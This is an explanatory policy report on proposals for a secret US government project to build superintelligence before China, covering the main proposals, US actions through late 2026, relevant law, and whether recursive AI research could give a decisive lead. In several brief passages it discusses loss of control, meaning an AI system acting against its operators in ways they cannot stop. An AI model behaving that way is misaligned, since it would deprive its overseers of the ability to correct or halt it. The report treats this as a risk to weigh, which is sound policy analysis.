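# The case for and against a secret US project to build superintelligence before China

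## What is being proposed, and how does the argument run?

Since 2024, several American researchers, officials and policy groups have argued that the United States government should take charge of building advanced artificial intelligence, with the urgency of the wartime atomic bomb programme, so that China does not build it first or steal it. Both supporters and critics call the idea a "Manhattan Project" for AI. The proposals vary considerably. In the boldest version, the government directs the country's only such effort and keeps the results secret. This report uses "the national project" to mean that version.

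Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Advocates often blur the two, with some justification. Levin and Maas (2020) point out in *Roadmap to a Roadmap* that a machine that could read English at high-school level could also memorise all of Wikipedia, so it would already be superhuman in many areas by the time it matched people in the rest. It might then improve further through an intelligence explosion, in which progress becomes rapid and self-reinforcing because AI systems do the research that improves AI.

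Developers train and run these systems with compute, the processing power supplied mostly by specialised chips. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up the finished system, so anyone who copies them has the system. A thief might also want the algorithmic secrets, the methods that let a developer train a better system with the same compute. A country's lead is the amount of time by which its best AI systems are ahead of another country's. A state has a decisive advantage if its lead is large enough for it to impose its will on all other states, including nuclear powers.

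### Where the idea came from

The phrase "intelligence explosion" goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing. *Singularity Race* (Hopkins, 2022) reproduces a 1965 passage in which Good reasoned that a machine better than any person at intellectual work could also design better machines. It would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, predicted in 1993 that humanity would become able to create such an intelligence. Writers in this tradition use "the singularity" to mean the period after that, when machines smarter than humans drive change faster than humans can follow.

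Levin and Maas asked when a government could usefully pay to speed up a technology's development. Their answer depends on a problem's "surface area", meaning how readily it divides into parts that many people can work on at once. They argue that if Washington had spent 40 per cent of GDP on nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would have had no working bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew which sub-problems to fund. By 1942 physicists did know, and spending sped up the work. A field in that condition is on the "runway", and a state that recognises this can make rapid progress.

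They thought in 2020 that the runway for AI most likely lay ahead. They allowed that it might have begun already, if simply enlarging existing models was enough, or that it might never appear, if success depended on one unforeseeable discovery. Governments can misjudge whether the runway has begun. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year between 1983 and 1993 on what would now count as an attempt at AGI, which was far too early.

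Levin and Maas's argument about incentives bears most directly on China. While AGI looks distant, they argue, a state gives up little by cooperating. Once AGI seems achievable with enough money, each government reasons that its rival could also race to build it, so it starts at once, even if it never wanted the technology for conquest. Levin and Maas warned of this danger, but the later proposals use much the same reasoning to argue for starting.

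In a master's thesis at the Command and General Staff College, Hopkins, a US Army major, argues that superintelligence could be the next "military revolution", after earlier ones such as the nation state and nuclear weapons, and warns that such revolutions tend to unseat the dominant power. The opinions are his own, not the Army's. In the "Singularity Race", one of his four imagined futures, great powers still cooperate economically, but governments take over AI development to avoid helping one another, because each sees a chance of permanent dominance. The thesis is weaker evidence for a race than its title suggests, because Hopkins wanted a worst case to plan against and so assumed from the outset that an adversary would build superintelligence first, by 2040, and could control it. In the starting conditions he chose, the first superintelligence arrives unexpectedly, quite possibly in the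 hands of a private owner.

### Four proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the idea to a much wider audience in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In its fourth chapter, *The Project*, he forecasts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. In his scenario, the leading labs merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers moves to a secure location. He doesn't expect the military to employ the researchers directly, though he says it might. He expects the Defense Department to work with the labs more as it does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, perhaps through a joint venture of cloud providers, AI labs and the government.

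Aschenbrenner's plan also includes allies, on the model of the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact in which Roosevelt and Churchill pooled their countries' work on the atomic bomb. Other states, including some non-democracies, would get a share of the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. Once the danger had passed, private companies would develop civilian uses, as Boeing did when it turned bomber technology into airliners. He wants the state in charge chiefly because of espionage, safety and the need for a lawful chain of command.

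Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is a prediction more than a recommendation. That is hard to take at face value, since in the same chapter he calls the project the only sane option and says it had better start early. The distinction still matters, because evidence that a government project would go badly does not weaken the prediction that one will happen. He concedes that he is not confident such a project would be competent.

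Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* gave the idea official backing. The Commission is a bipartisan panel that Congress created in 2000 to advise it on relations with China, and all twelve members voted for the report. The first of its 32 recommendations is that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority, with funding, to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The secretary of defense would give AI-related items a "DX rating", which marks top-priority orders in the Pentagon's purchasing system. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that match or beat humans in every cognitive domain and "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is usually called superintelligence.

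The recommendation does not mention secrecy, a closed site or merging the labs. Reuters correspondent Anna Tong, in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, reported that the commissioners stressed public-private partnerships and gave no specific investment strategies. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the work would have to run through contracts with AI companies and that the commissioners had more or less left the details to the executive branch. He cited the Apollo programme alongside the Manhattan Project because both had relied on contracts with industry. The Commission, then, uses the name "Manhattan Project" to mean money and urgency. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, also want an AGI mega-project but still think the name is a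 bad choice. They consider the Manhattan Project too narrow a model and prefer Apollo, which they describe as a whole-of-society initiative.

In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, addressed a memo titled *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* to the incoming president. It departs from Aschenbrenner on the basic question of how many projects to run. The think tank reasoned that AGI is "not a pure hardware game", so the country can run several "moonshots" in parallel, and that trying different approaches at once raises the odds that one succeeds. One of them would be a large AGI computing cluster on a military installation, commanded by a general officer under the president's AI czar, much as in Operation Warp Speed, the Covid vaccine programme. The memo also proposes an infrastructure bank, tighter export controls, and a set of options for the president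 to "destroy, disrupt, or delay" AGI systems that others have turned into weapons against the United States. Its only recommendation on nationalising the labs is to clarify who does what.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is the most detailed treatment of the proposal. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, intelligence professionals and former special forces operators. They don't argue for one exact configuration, but they outline a public-private partnership under the Department of Energy. Most of the specialists they asked, including some inside government, doubted that officials could run frontier AI work from day to day, so the department would provide only high-level supervision and oversee security, control of the AI and the chain of command. The project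 would need a new data centre with security designed in from the start. It would also try to slow China's work, and the Harrises give this and security priority over faster progress at home.

The case for a state programme no longer rests on a lack of private money, which was once the obvious reason for one. In 2020, Levin and Maas scaled the Manhattan Project's peak budget to the modern US economy, got roughly $80 billion a year, and judged that private companies could not afford an effort of that size. Harris and Harris cite an expected $300 billion of infrastructure spending in 2025 by the largest cloud companies alone, most of it for AI. They think a secured national project would cost significantly more each year and doubt that the government could pay for all of it, so they would let private investors earn returns on whatever the project can safely sell.

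### State direction, one project, secrecy

Albert Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt led to little more than a committee, and Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that the full-scale Manhattan Project started only in December 1941. It took about three and a half years and, at its peak, about 0.4 per cent of US GDP, according to Levin and Maas. Roosevelt knew that the federal government lacked the technical and managerial capacity for the job and enlisted industrial firms such as DuPont and Union Carbide, according to Poneman (2024), in *Putting [the Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*. Leading scientists worked at a remote government site. Aschenbrenner writes that Congress and even the vice president did not know about the project.

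That programme was run by the state, through a single organisation, in deep secrecy. These three features can occur separately, though people who borrow the programme's name tend to assume that they belong together. NASA directed Apollo in public view, a government can fund rival teams, and a company can guard its secrets without any government. The four proposals combine these features in different ways.

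| Proposal | State direction | A single project | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Yes, probably through a joint venture on the defence-contractor model | Yes; the leading labs merge | Secure site, extreme vetting, constant monitoring; Congress knows |
| U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Funding, contracts and priority orders; the executive branch settles the form | One programme, many companies, no merger | No mention |
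| Special Competitive Studies Project | Yes for the military-site cluster; open for the rest | No; several at once | Protection for weights and code, no closed project |
| Harris and Harris | The Energy Department supervises and companies do the technical work | One national project, exact structure open | Strict for weights and methods; the project itself is impossible to hide |

Only Aschenbrenner clearly asks for all three, though Harris and Harris come close. The Commission, whose recommendation has the most official standing, asks for government funding and priority but does not specify the rest. Anyone who cites it in support of a secret superintelligence laboratory is adding a good deal that the commissioners did not write.

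Secrecy can mean hiding that a project exists or hiding what it produces. None of the four proposals involves hiding the project's existence, as the US did in wartime. Aschenbrenner thinks the country probably shouldn't repeat the wartime practice of keeping Congress uninformed, and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. Harris and Harris report that everyone they spoke to agreed that a superintelligence project's energy use would reveal it to adversaries. Intelligence specialists told them that spreading the computers over several states would not solve the problem, because the links between sites would be too vulnerable. Harris and Harris also want Washington to commit publicly to democratic oversight, partly to win over other countries. The version worth testing is therefore a project that China knows about from the beginning but whose weights and methods it cannot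 get.

### The argument, premise by premise

No single document among the four sets the argument out as a list. Assembled from all of them, it has six premises:

1. Developers can build superintelligence soon.
2. The first state to have it gains a decisive advantage.
3. China will get it if the United States does not.
4. Private companies cannot keep it from China.
5. A secret state project can build it first and hold on to it.
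6. The dangers of doing this are smaller than the dangers of not doing it.

If all six are true, the United States should start the national project. Advocates state most of them with confidence. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence by 2030. Harris and Harris say there is no guarantee that it comes soon, but they write of a "decisive – possibly permanent" advantage for the United States. According to The Washington Times (2024), Kuiken said that if China got to AGI first, the United States would find itself at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage".

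The first three premises together support only the conclusion that America should hurry. Contracts, subsidies and faster permits might be enough for that, and the Commission's recommendation goes little further. The argument for secrecy and state control also needs the claims that companies will leak and that a state project will not. A person can therefore accept everything the commissioners say about China and still reject the national project.

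The premises about China are also in some tension. If China's main route to superintelligence is to steal it from American labs, tight security achieves a great deal, but it is no longer obvious that China would get the technology if the United States held back, because there would be less to steal. If China can get there unaided, the fear of coming second is well founded, but security only delays China. The argument works best if China is strong enough to arrive eventually but far enough behind for theft to matter. Harris and Harris assert both that Chinese labs are "genuine contenders, even absent espionage" and that until the American labs are secure "there is no lead for us to lose".

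The argument also fails if any one of its six premises is false. Someone who gave each premise an 80 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would put the chance that all six are true at about 26 per cent. The premises are not independent, and an advocate can fairly reply that people insure against much less likely events. But that reply works only if the project would do little harm compared with the disaster it is meant to prevent, or at least would not cause a disaster of its own, so the argument still depends on how the two dangers compare.

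The advocates are less sure about that comparison than their slogans suggest. When Axios asked Kuiken about loss of control, which means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop, he granted that there were risks along the way but said he would still rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese. His answer assumes that whoever builds the system will control it, which is what Axios was asking about. Harris and Harris do address the problem, and call a Chinese superintelligence, or an American one that nobody can effectively control, far worse than the expense and disruption of acting now. They also accept that a national project might itself produce an uncontrollable American system, and that if the builders got close to superintelligence before they had reliable means of control, continuing "could create more problems than it solves".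 They want the project to be able to halt, and they want better intelligence on China partly so that the United States can choose not to build superintelligence at all.

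## Has the United States begun such a project?

The public record up to early December 2026 shows no sign that the United States has begun such a project. The federal government has started a large programme of AI for science, asked companies for an early look at their most capable models, signed a voluntary accord with six of them and set up two task forces. None of these steps puts the government in charge of building superintelligence. A classified programme could exist without appearing in the public record.

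The government's use of the term "super intelligence" has become a poor guide to whether it has begun such a project. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications where the law allows, as El Cronista reported in *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* Only the name has changed; for example, the "super intelligence" in the title of the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) refers to the kind of AI scientists already use.

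### The Genesis Mission

Those awards belong to the Genesis Mission, the programme that sounds most like the national project. Trump created it on 24 November 2025 with an order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), that called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". He put the Energy Department in charge, the same department Harris and Harris would choose to supervise a superintelligence project.

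Under the order, the department must build a shared computing platform for science. The platform connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud services to the government's scientific datasets. Researchers can use it to train models for particular sciences and build AI agents that test hypotheses or run experiments, sometimes in robotic laboratories. The energy secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 problems in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The order does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

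The grants fit that description. In October 2026 the department awarded $159 million to 12 projects, which ExecutiveGov lists in *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026). Commonwealth Fusion Systems will model a fusion device, a team in Illinois will look for better ways to extract rare earths, and Fermilab will use AI to design electronics that survive extreme cold and radiation. The first year's portfolio has 297 projects, chosen from more than 5,000 proposals. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, wants to double the productivity of American research within a decade, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

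Gil also says that money limits him. FedScoop reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, but both chambers of Congress rejected the White House's request for a $1.2 billion AI and quantum office at the Energy Department. A Senate draft would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three of the department's offices, roughly 0.6 per cent of the $80 billion a year that Levin and Maas calculated for a modern Manhattan Project. In June, CoinGeek, a cryptocurrency news site relaying a report by the news agency UPI, put the budget at $1 billion, with Japan paying half as the first foreign partner. That is hard to reconcile with FedScoop's figures, and I would not rely on it.

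Companies supply much of the rest. Eleven pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI, according to FedScoop's *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*. So the companies lend the government their technology but give it no say in how they build it. According to MeriTalk, research teams usually keep their inventions, and the government gets rights to use them.

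A supporter of the national project could still regard Genesis as groundwork. The order requires the energy secretary to write standard agreements with outside partners, set rules for classified material and vet everyone who uses the platform. A later president who wanted a closed project would find some of the necessary procedures already in place. But Gil's stated aim is to open these tools to scientists and engineers across the country, which is nearly the opposite of what a closed project would do.

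### Voluntary review, a voluntary accord and two task forces

Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), involved the government more closely with the companies' own models. Frontier models, the most advanced systems, had become good at finding old flaws in important software. In April, Anthropic had limited its new model, Mythos, to selected partners so that they could strengthen their defences first. Under the order, developers may give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before release (CBS News, *Trump signs AI executive order to give government early look*). *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability.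 The secrecy applies to these tests, and the companies keep their models.

The order also states that it must not be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Trump had pulled a nearly identical draft in late May. CBS News quotes him explaining that the draft might get in the way of America's lead over China. Trump thus treated the race with China, which advocates of the national project cite as a reason for state control, as a reason to keep the state out.

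He took the same approach with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September. Executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI promised outside reviews, risk assessments and internal checks on their models. El Cronista describes the accord as voluntary and apparently without legal force.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, headed by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It coordinates federal policy and answers to Trump and his chief of staff, the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and the members include Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group's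 task is to write a report within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027, though a secret project might well have similar overseers. At its first meeting it asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, according to RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The reported charter also covers the question of whether labs should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches. Such a duty would be a real extension of state power, but far short of the government running a lab.

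The Justice Department created its own task force on 5 November to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. Attorney General Todd Blanche said that development would "continue to be powered by American innovators", according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The risk of theft is one of the main reasons advocates give for a closed project, and here the administration has assigned prosecutors to address it.

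On 3 December officials met the six signatories to set dates. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). An independent board committee at each company will aim to meet by 31 January to review compliance.

| Step | State direction | A single project | Secrecy |
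|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Yes, over AI for science; not over frontier labs | One programme, 297 projects | Rules for sensitive data; public awards |
| Order on early access, June 2026 | No; companies volunteer | No | Classified tests; models stay private |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | No; companies police themselves | No; six competitors | None |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Coordinates agencies and advises | No | None announced |
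| Justice Department task force, November 2026 | Enforces the law | No | Protects companies' technology from theft and misuse |
| Meeting with companies, December 2026 | Agrees dates for voluntary controls | No | None |

### What a classified programme could hide

Harris and Harris's sources thought that the energy use of a superintelligence project would reveal it. That is a good reason to doubt that the government has secretly built a giant data centre of its own, but a weaker reason to doubt that it has hired one. A satellite can show a large computing site and its power supply, but not who commissioned the work inside. A classified contract with a company that already runs such sites could look like ordinary commercial growth.

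Smaller efforts would be even easier to hide. Officials could have drawn up plans to take over a lab in an emergency, or they could be adapting commercial models for intelligence work in secure facilities. Neither would amount to the national project, though the takeover plans could help it start sooner. A full merger of the leading labs would be much harder to hide, because thousands of employees, investors and customers would notice.

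### What the law already allows

The steps so far rely mostly on companies' consent. A president who wanted to go further could draw on several laws, though all of them were written for other purposes.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the most useful law for obtaining equipment. It allows the president to make companies put defence orders ahead of other customers, the power behind the "DX rating" that the U.S.-China Commission recommended. The president can also use the Act to finance new production and to shield some cooperation between competitors from antitrust law. These powers suit chips, generators and data-centre capacity better than research, because the rules let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not normally provide, and it is doubtful that an official could use the Act to make a lab invent a new system or surrender its weights. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with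 Anthropic raised the question of compulsion publicly. President Biden had used the Act more modestly in 2023, to make developers report their largest training runs, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Act does not let the government make a company's research secret.

To keep the project secret, advocates would most like a law resembling the Atomic Energy Act. Under that act, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel is "born secret," meaning it is restricted from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The act doesn't cover AI methods, so Congress would have to pass a new law, which might not survive in court. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere,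 and no higher court ever decided whether the rule was constitutional. A law for AI would also come late, since researchers around the world already know a great deal about how to train AI models.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can order a private inventor to keep an invention secret, for a year at a time, if a defence agency believes that publishing it would harm national security. But it can do so only if the inventor applies for a patent. Labs tend to protect their best training methods as trade secrets, and they have no need to patent model weights.

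Ordinary classification fits such a project best. Under the executive order on classification, officials can classify information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. If the Pentagon paid a lab to train a model under a classified contract, it could classify the weights and require cleared staff and secure premises. Defence companies routinely work this way, and Aschenbrenner assumes something similar in his comparison with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The lab's commercial models and earlier discoveries would stay outside the contract unless the company agreed to include them.

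The government could thus start a secret project with a willing company under existing law. Forcing AI labs to merge into such a project would probably require a statute and a great deal of money. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress.

The November 2026 elections made both harder to obtain. Novak reported in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This* that an early count gave Democrats at least 54 Senate seats and 252 House seats in the Congress that meets in January. He expects them to investigate the companies' dealings with Trump. Even if Democrats won every seat then undecided, they would lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. A new law for or against a national project would therefore require either Trump's agreement or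 many Republicans voting against him.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast so far

Aschenbrenner expected Washington to become alarmed around 2026 or 2027, before the project he forecast for 2027 or 2028. He looks right about the alarm. In late November 2026, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, warned that "superintelligence is arriving" and that people might lose control of it. Representative Yassamin Ansari responded that Congress should pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

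In public, at least, some frightened politicians now want nobody to build superintelligence, while the president wants private companies to continue. Aschenbrenner had predicted that fear would lead officials to ask whether they need a Manhattan Project. The labs remain competitors. The current Congress refused $1.2 billion for a far less ambitious purpose, whereas Aschenbrenner imagined Congress appropriating trillions of dollars.

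It is too early to call the forecast wrong, since its window runs to the end of 2028. A major theft, a successful Chinese system or a serious accident could change the politics in weeks, and the Super Intelligence Force has not yet reported. But the evidence so far supports only the first half of the forecast, and the second half does not necessarily follow from the first.

### Why a project is not inevitable

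One can accept Aschenbrenner's premises about spending, progress and military importance and still doubt his conclusion. Every modern army depends on electricity, steel, explosives and computing, and governments buy all of these from largely private industries. The secret part is the last stage, in which engineers turn general materials into a particular weapon. A rival that can make jet engines still can't build a B-2 bomber without the designs and the people who understand them. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state controls so much of their supply chain. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, likewise argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

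On this view, the important question is how much work it takes to make a general model useful to the military. An example in Aschenbrenner's own essay helps his critics. In 2024 GPT-4 could solve only about 2 per cent of the problems in a test of real software engineering, but Devin, an agent product that wraps extra software around a model, solved 14 to 23 per cent. If most of the military value comes from such additions, along with secret data and plans, the government can protect those and buy the model as it buys other supplies.

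Mythos weakens this argument. A commercial model that can find dangerous flaws in critical software is closer to a finished weapon than electricity is, which is why officials wanted to see such models early. Superintelligence would weaken the argument further, because it could presumably design its own additions, so a thief who copied the weights would get most of what mattered. Even so, when the US government faced a milder version of the problem in 2026, it settled for voluntary testing, while the president was insisting that America had to stay ahead of China.

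## Could the first state to build superintelligence dominate the others?

The case for a national project depends on the claim that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, even over nuclear powers. Few people doubt that superintelligence would be useful in war, but this claim is stronger. If it is false, a country that came second could recover from the setback, and there is much less reason to hurry.

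### How a short lead could grow

The usual account begins with AI taking over AI research. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who oppose a national project, imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. On paper, that is the labour of a million researchers. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, they point out, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* adds that better software alone might produce such gains on existing chips, so progress would not have to wait for new chip factories.

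The leader enters this period first, so for some months it progresses quickly while its rival continues at the old pace, and a short lead grows into a large advantage in capability. The leader then uses its AI to develop weapons. Aschenbrenner, in *Situational Awareness*, expects the entire US arsenal to be obsolete by the early 2030s and thinks a lead of months could decide a war.

In the last step, the new weapons defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. Deterrence depends on a second strike, which is a country's ability to destroy its attacker even after suffering a nuclear attack. To preserve this ability, nuclear powers hide some of their missiles in submarines or move them around on trucks. Aschenbrenner fears that swarms of stealthy drones could destroy a country's nuclear forces before it could use them.

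Hendrycks and his co-authors distinguish two outcomes that advocates often treat as one. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state defeat its rivals even though their nuclear weapons still worked. It might come from a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure, or from new kinds of drones. A "strategic monopoly" would also neutralize rivals' nuclear weapons. AI might make the ocean "transparent", so that submarines could not hide, or locate every mobile launcher. It might also enable a missile defence that could stop any missiles that survived a first attack.

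Only a strategic monopoly is a decisive advantage. A state with subnuclear dominance might win a war over Taiwan, but it could not safely demand anything the loser would use nuclear weapons to keep.

### An illustration: a six-month lead

Suppose country A automates AI research six months before country B, and A's research immediately runs ten times faster. In those six months, A makes five years' worth of progress at the old speed (0.5 × 10 = 5), while B only reaches the point where A began. Even if B then speeds up by the same factor, it stays five years of ordinary research behind. That is like the gap between today's AI and the AI of late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared.

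If automation only doubles the speed of progress, the same six months equal one year of progress at the original speed (0.5 × 2 = 1). A one-year gap between models matters a good deal in hacking, for example, but has not so far let one state dictate to another.

Many researchers take the tenfold figure seriously. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half of them saw at least an even chance that technology in general would advance more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

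The illustration overstates A's advantage, though, because ordinary progress has two sources and A can speed up only one of them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of both. Better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year, and the compute developers use to train their models has grown four- to fivefold each year. Together these multiply "effective compute", meaning compute adjusted for better methods, by roughly 13 a year. Automated researchers can improve methods faster, but they can't make factories deliver chips sooner. Five years of better methods alone multiply effective compute by 243 (3 to the power of 5), which ordinary progress would achieve in a little more than two years. In the twofold case, A gains about five months. Some methods also help only in very large training runs,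 so A might discover them before it had enough chips to use them.

The difference between two and ten matters because, as Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap*, a decisive advantage requires two conditions. Superintelligence must bring an extremely rapid leap in military capability, and it must be able to undermine existing deterrents, especially nuclear ones. If the improvement is gradual, other states have time to interfere, or to build their own systems and stay roughly level. Katzke and Futerman grant both conditions, without claiming that either will hold, to argue that a race would be disastrous even on its advocates' own assumptions.

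### Is AI research speeding itself up?

AI already does much of the work inside the leading labs. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Anthropic says its model Claude writes 80 per cent of its code, up from less than 5 per cent before the company previewed its coding agent in early 2025. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared AI with its researchers at choosing the next step in a research project, its 2025 models made the better choice half the time, and Mythos did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. At OpenAI, the median researcher's spending on AI agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) describes.

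All of these figures come from the companies themselves, and most measure activity. A lab that produces eight times as much code does not necessarily make eight times as many discoveries.

Nine economists led by Tom Cunningham of the research group METR tried to find out whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and chips stopped growing. They trace a loop in which better AI makes research more productive, more productive research improves the methods, and better methods produce better AI. Progress accelerates if each trip around the loop yields a bigger gain than the one before, but the acceleration fades if the gains shrink.

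They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. In the past, methods have improved by about the same percentage as research effort has increased. Making the methods about 2.7 times as efficient has added about 6.5 points to the score. So if one extra point made research 15 per cent more productive, the methods would improve by about 15 per cent, adding roughly one more point (6.5 × 0.15 ≈ 1), and the loop would just sustain itself. Anthropic would meet this threshold if switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8, a gain of one point, made its research 15 per cent more productive.

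The best available estimate is that each one-point rise in Claude's score makes Anthropic's engineers about 9 per cent more productive. The score rose by 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Opus 4.8, and the estimate spreads over those points the roughly fourfold productivity gain that the engineers reported to the company. At that rate, each point leads to only about 0.6 of another. The economists think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The engineers would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over the same 16 points to reach the threshold at which each point leads to one more.

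That is evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration so far, but not very reassuring evidence. The 9 per cent is an average over a period in which the benefits were growing, so the newest models may be worth more per point than the older ones. Two of the economists wrote for METR (2026) that they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration, and they called their calibration very loose.

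Country A doesn't need a permanent acceleration, either. A burst that faded after a year could still give it six months at high speed. The obstacle to a tenfold burst is the part of research that AI cannot speed up. OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its 2024 research compute for experiments, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and even a brilliant automated researcher has to wait for an experiment to finish. If waiting takes up a fifth of a project's time, the project can run at most five times faster, however fast everything else becomes. For a tenfold gain, waiting has to take up less than a tenth of that time.

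In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out a related limit, that growth cannot become near-vertical unless the time needed for each cycle of the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. If each new generation of AI takes three months to train and test, a six-month lead allows two generations.

A test by METR suggests that agents are still some way from replacing researchers. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, and 82 successive improvements have made the training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models the code as it stood after the 78th record and a budget of up to $10,000, and they contributed only small gains, The Decoder reports. The test was hard because people had already found the easy improvements, but agents would have to make such late, difficult gains to run a whole research programme. *An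 Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares today's agents to a robot that helps with the apple harvest, and notes that many observers think agents have picked only the low-hanging fruit.

Fully automating AI research could make progress much faster. In a simple simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), AI takes over all software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors. Within six years the simulation reaches a "singularity", where the growth curve heads to infinity by a finite date. But the simulation assumes full automation, so it cannot show when or whether that will happen. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI could build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. In 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters, who have outstanding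 records of prediction, how likely it was that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said 20 per cent and the median superforecaster said 8 per cent.

The evidence so far is closer to the twofold version of the illustration than to the tenfold one. Technical workers METR surveyed in 2026 thought AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and individual productivity rises faster than the pace of research as a whole. An advocate could fairly say that the national project is meant for 2028, not 2026, but then the claim that a lead of months would be decisive depends on a forecast of research speeds that nobody has yet observed.

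### From invention to military power

Even a very fast period of AI research would not speed up everything else equally. Cunningham and colleagues expect the quickest gains in tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. They think AI could quickly get better at improving AI while making slower progress at messier work. Cyberweapons would come sooner because they are software and need no factory, while a new sensor for finding submarines would take longer because someone has to test it at sea. If that is right, subnuclear dominance would come well before a strategic monopoly.

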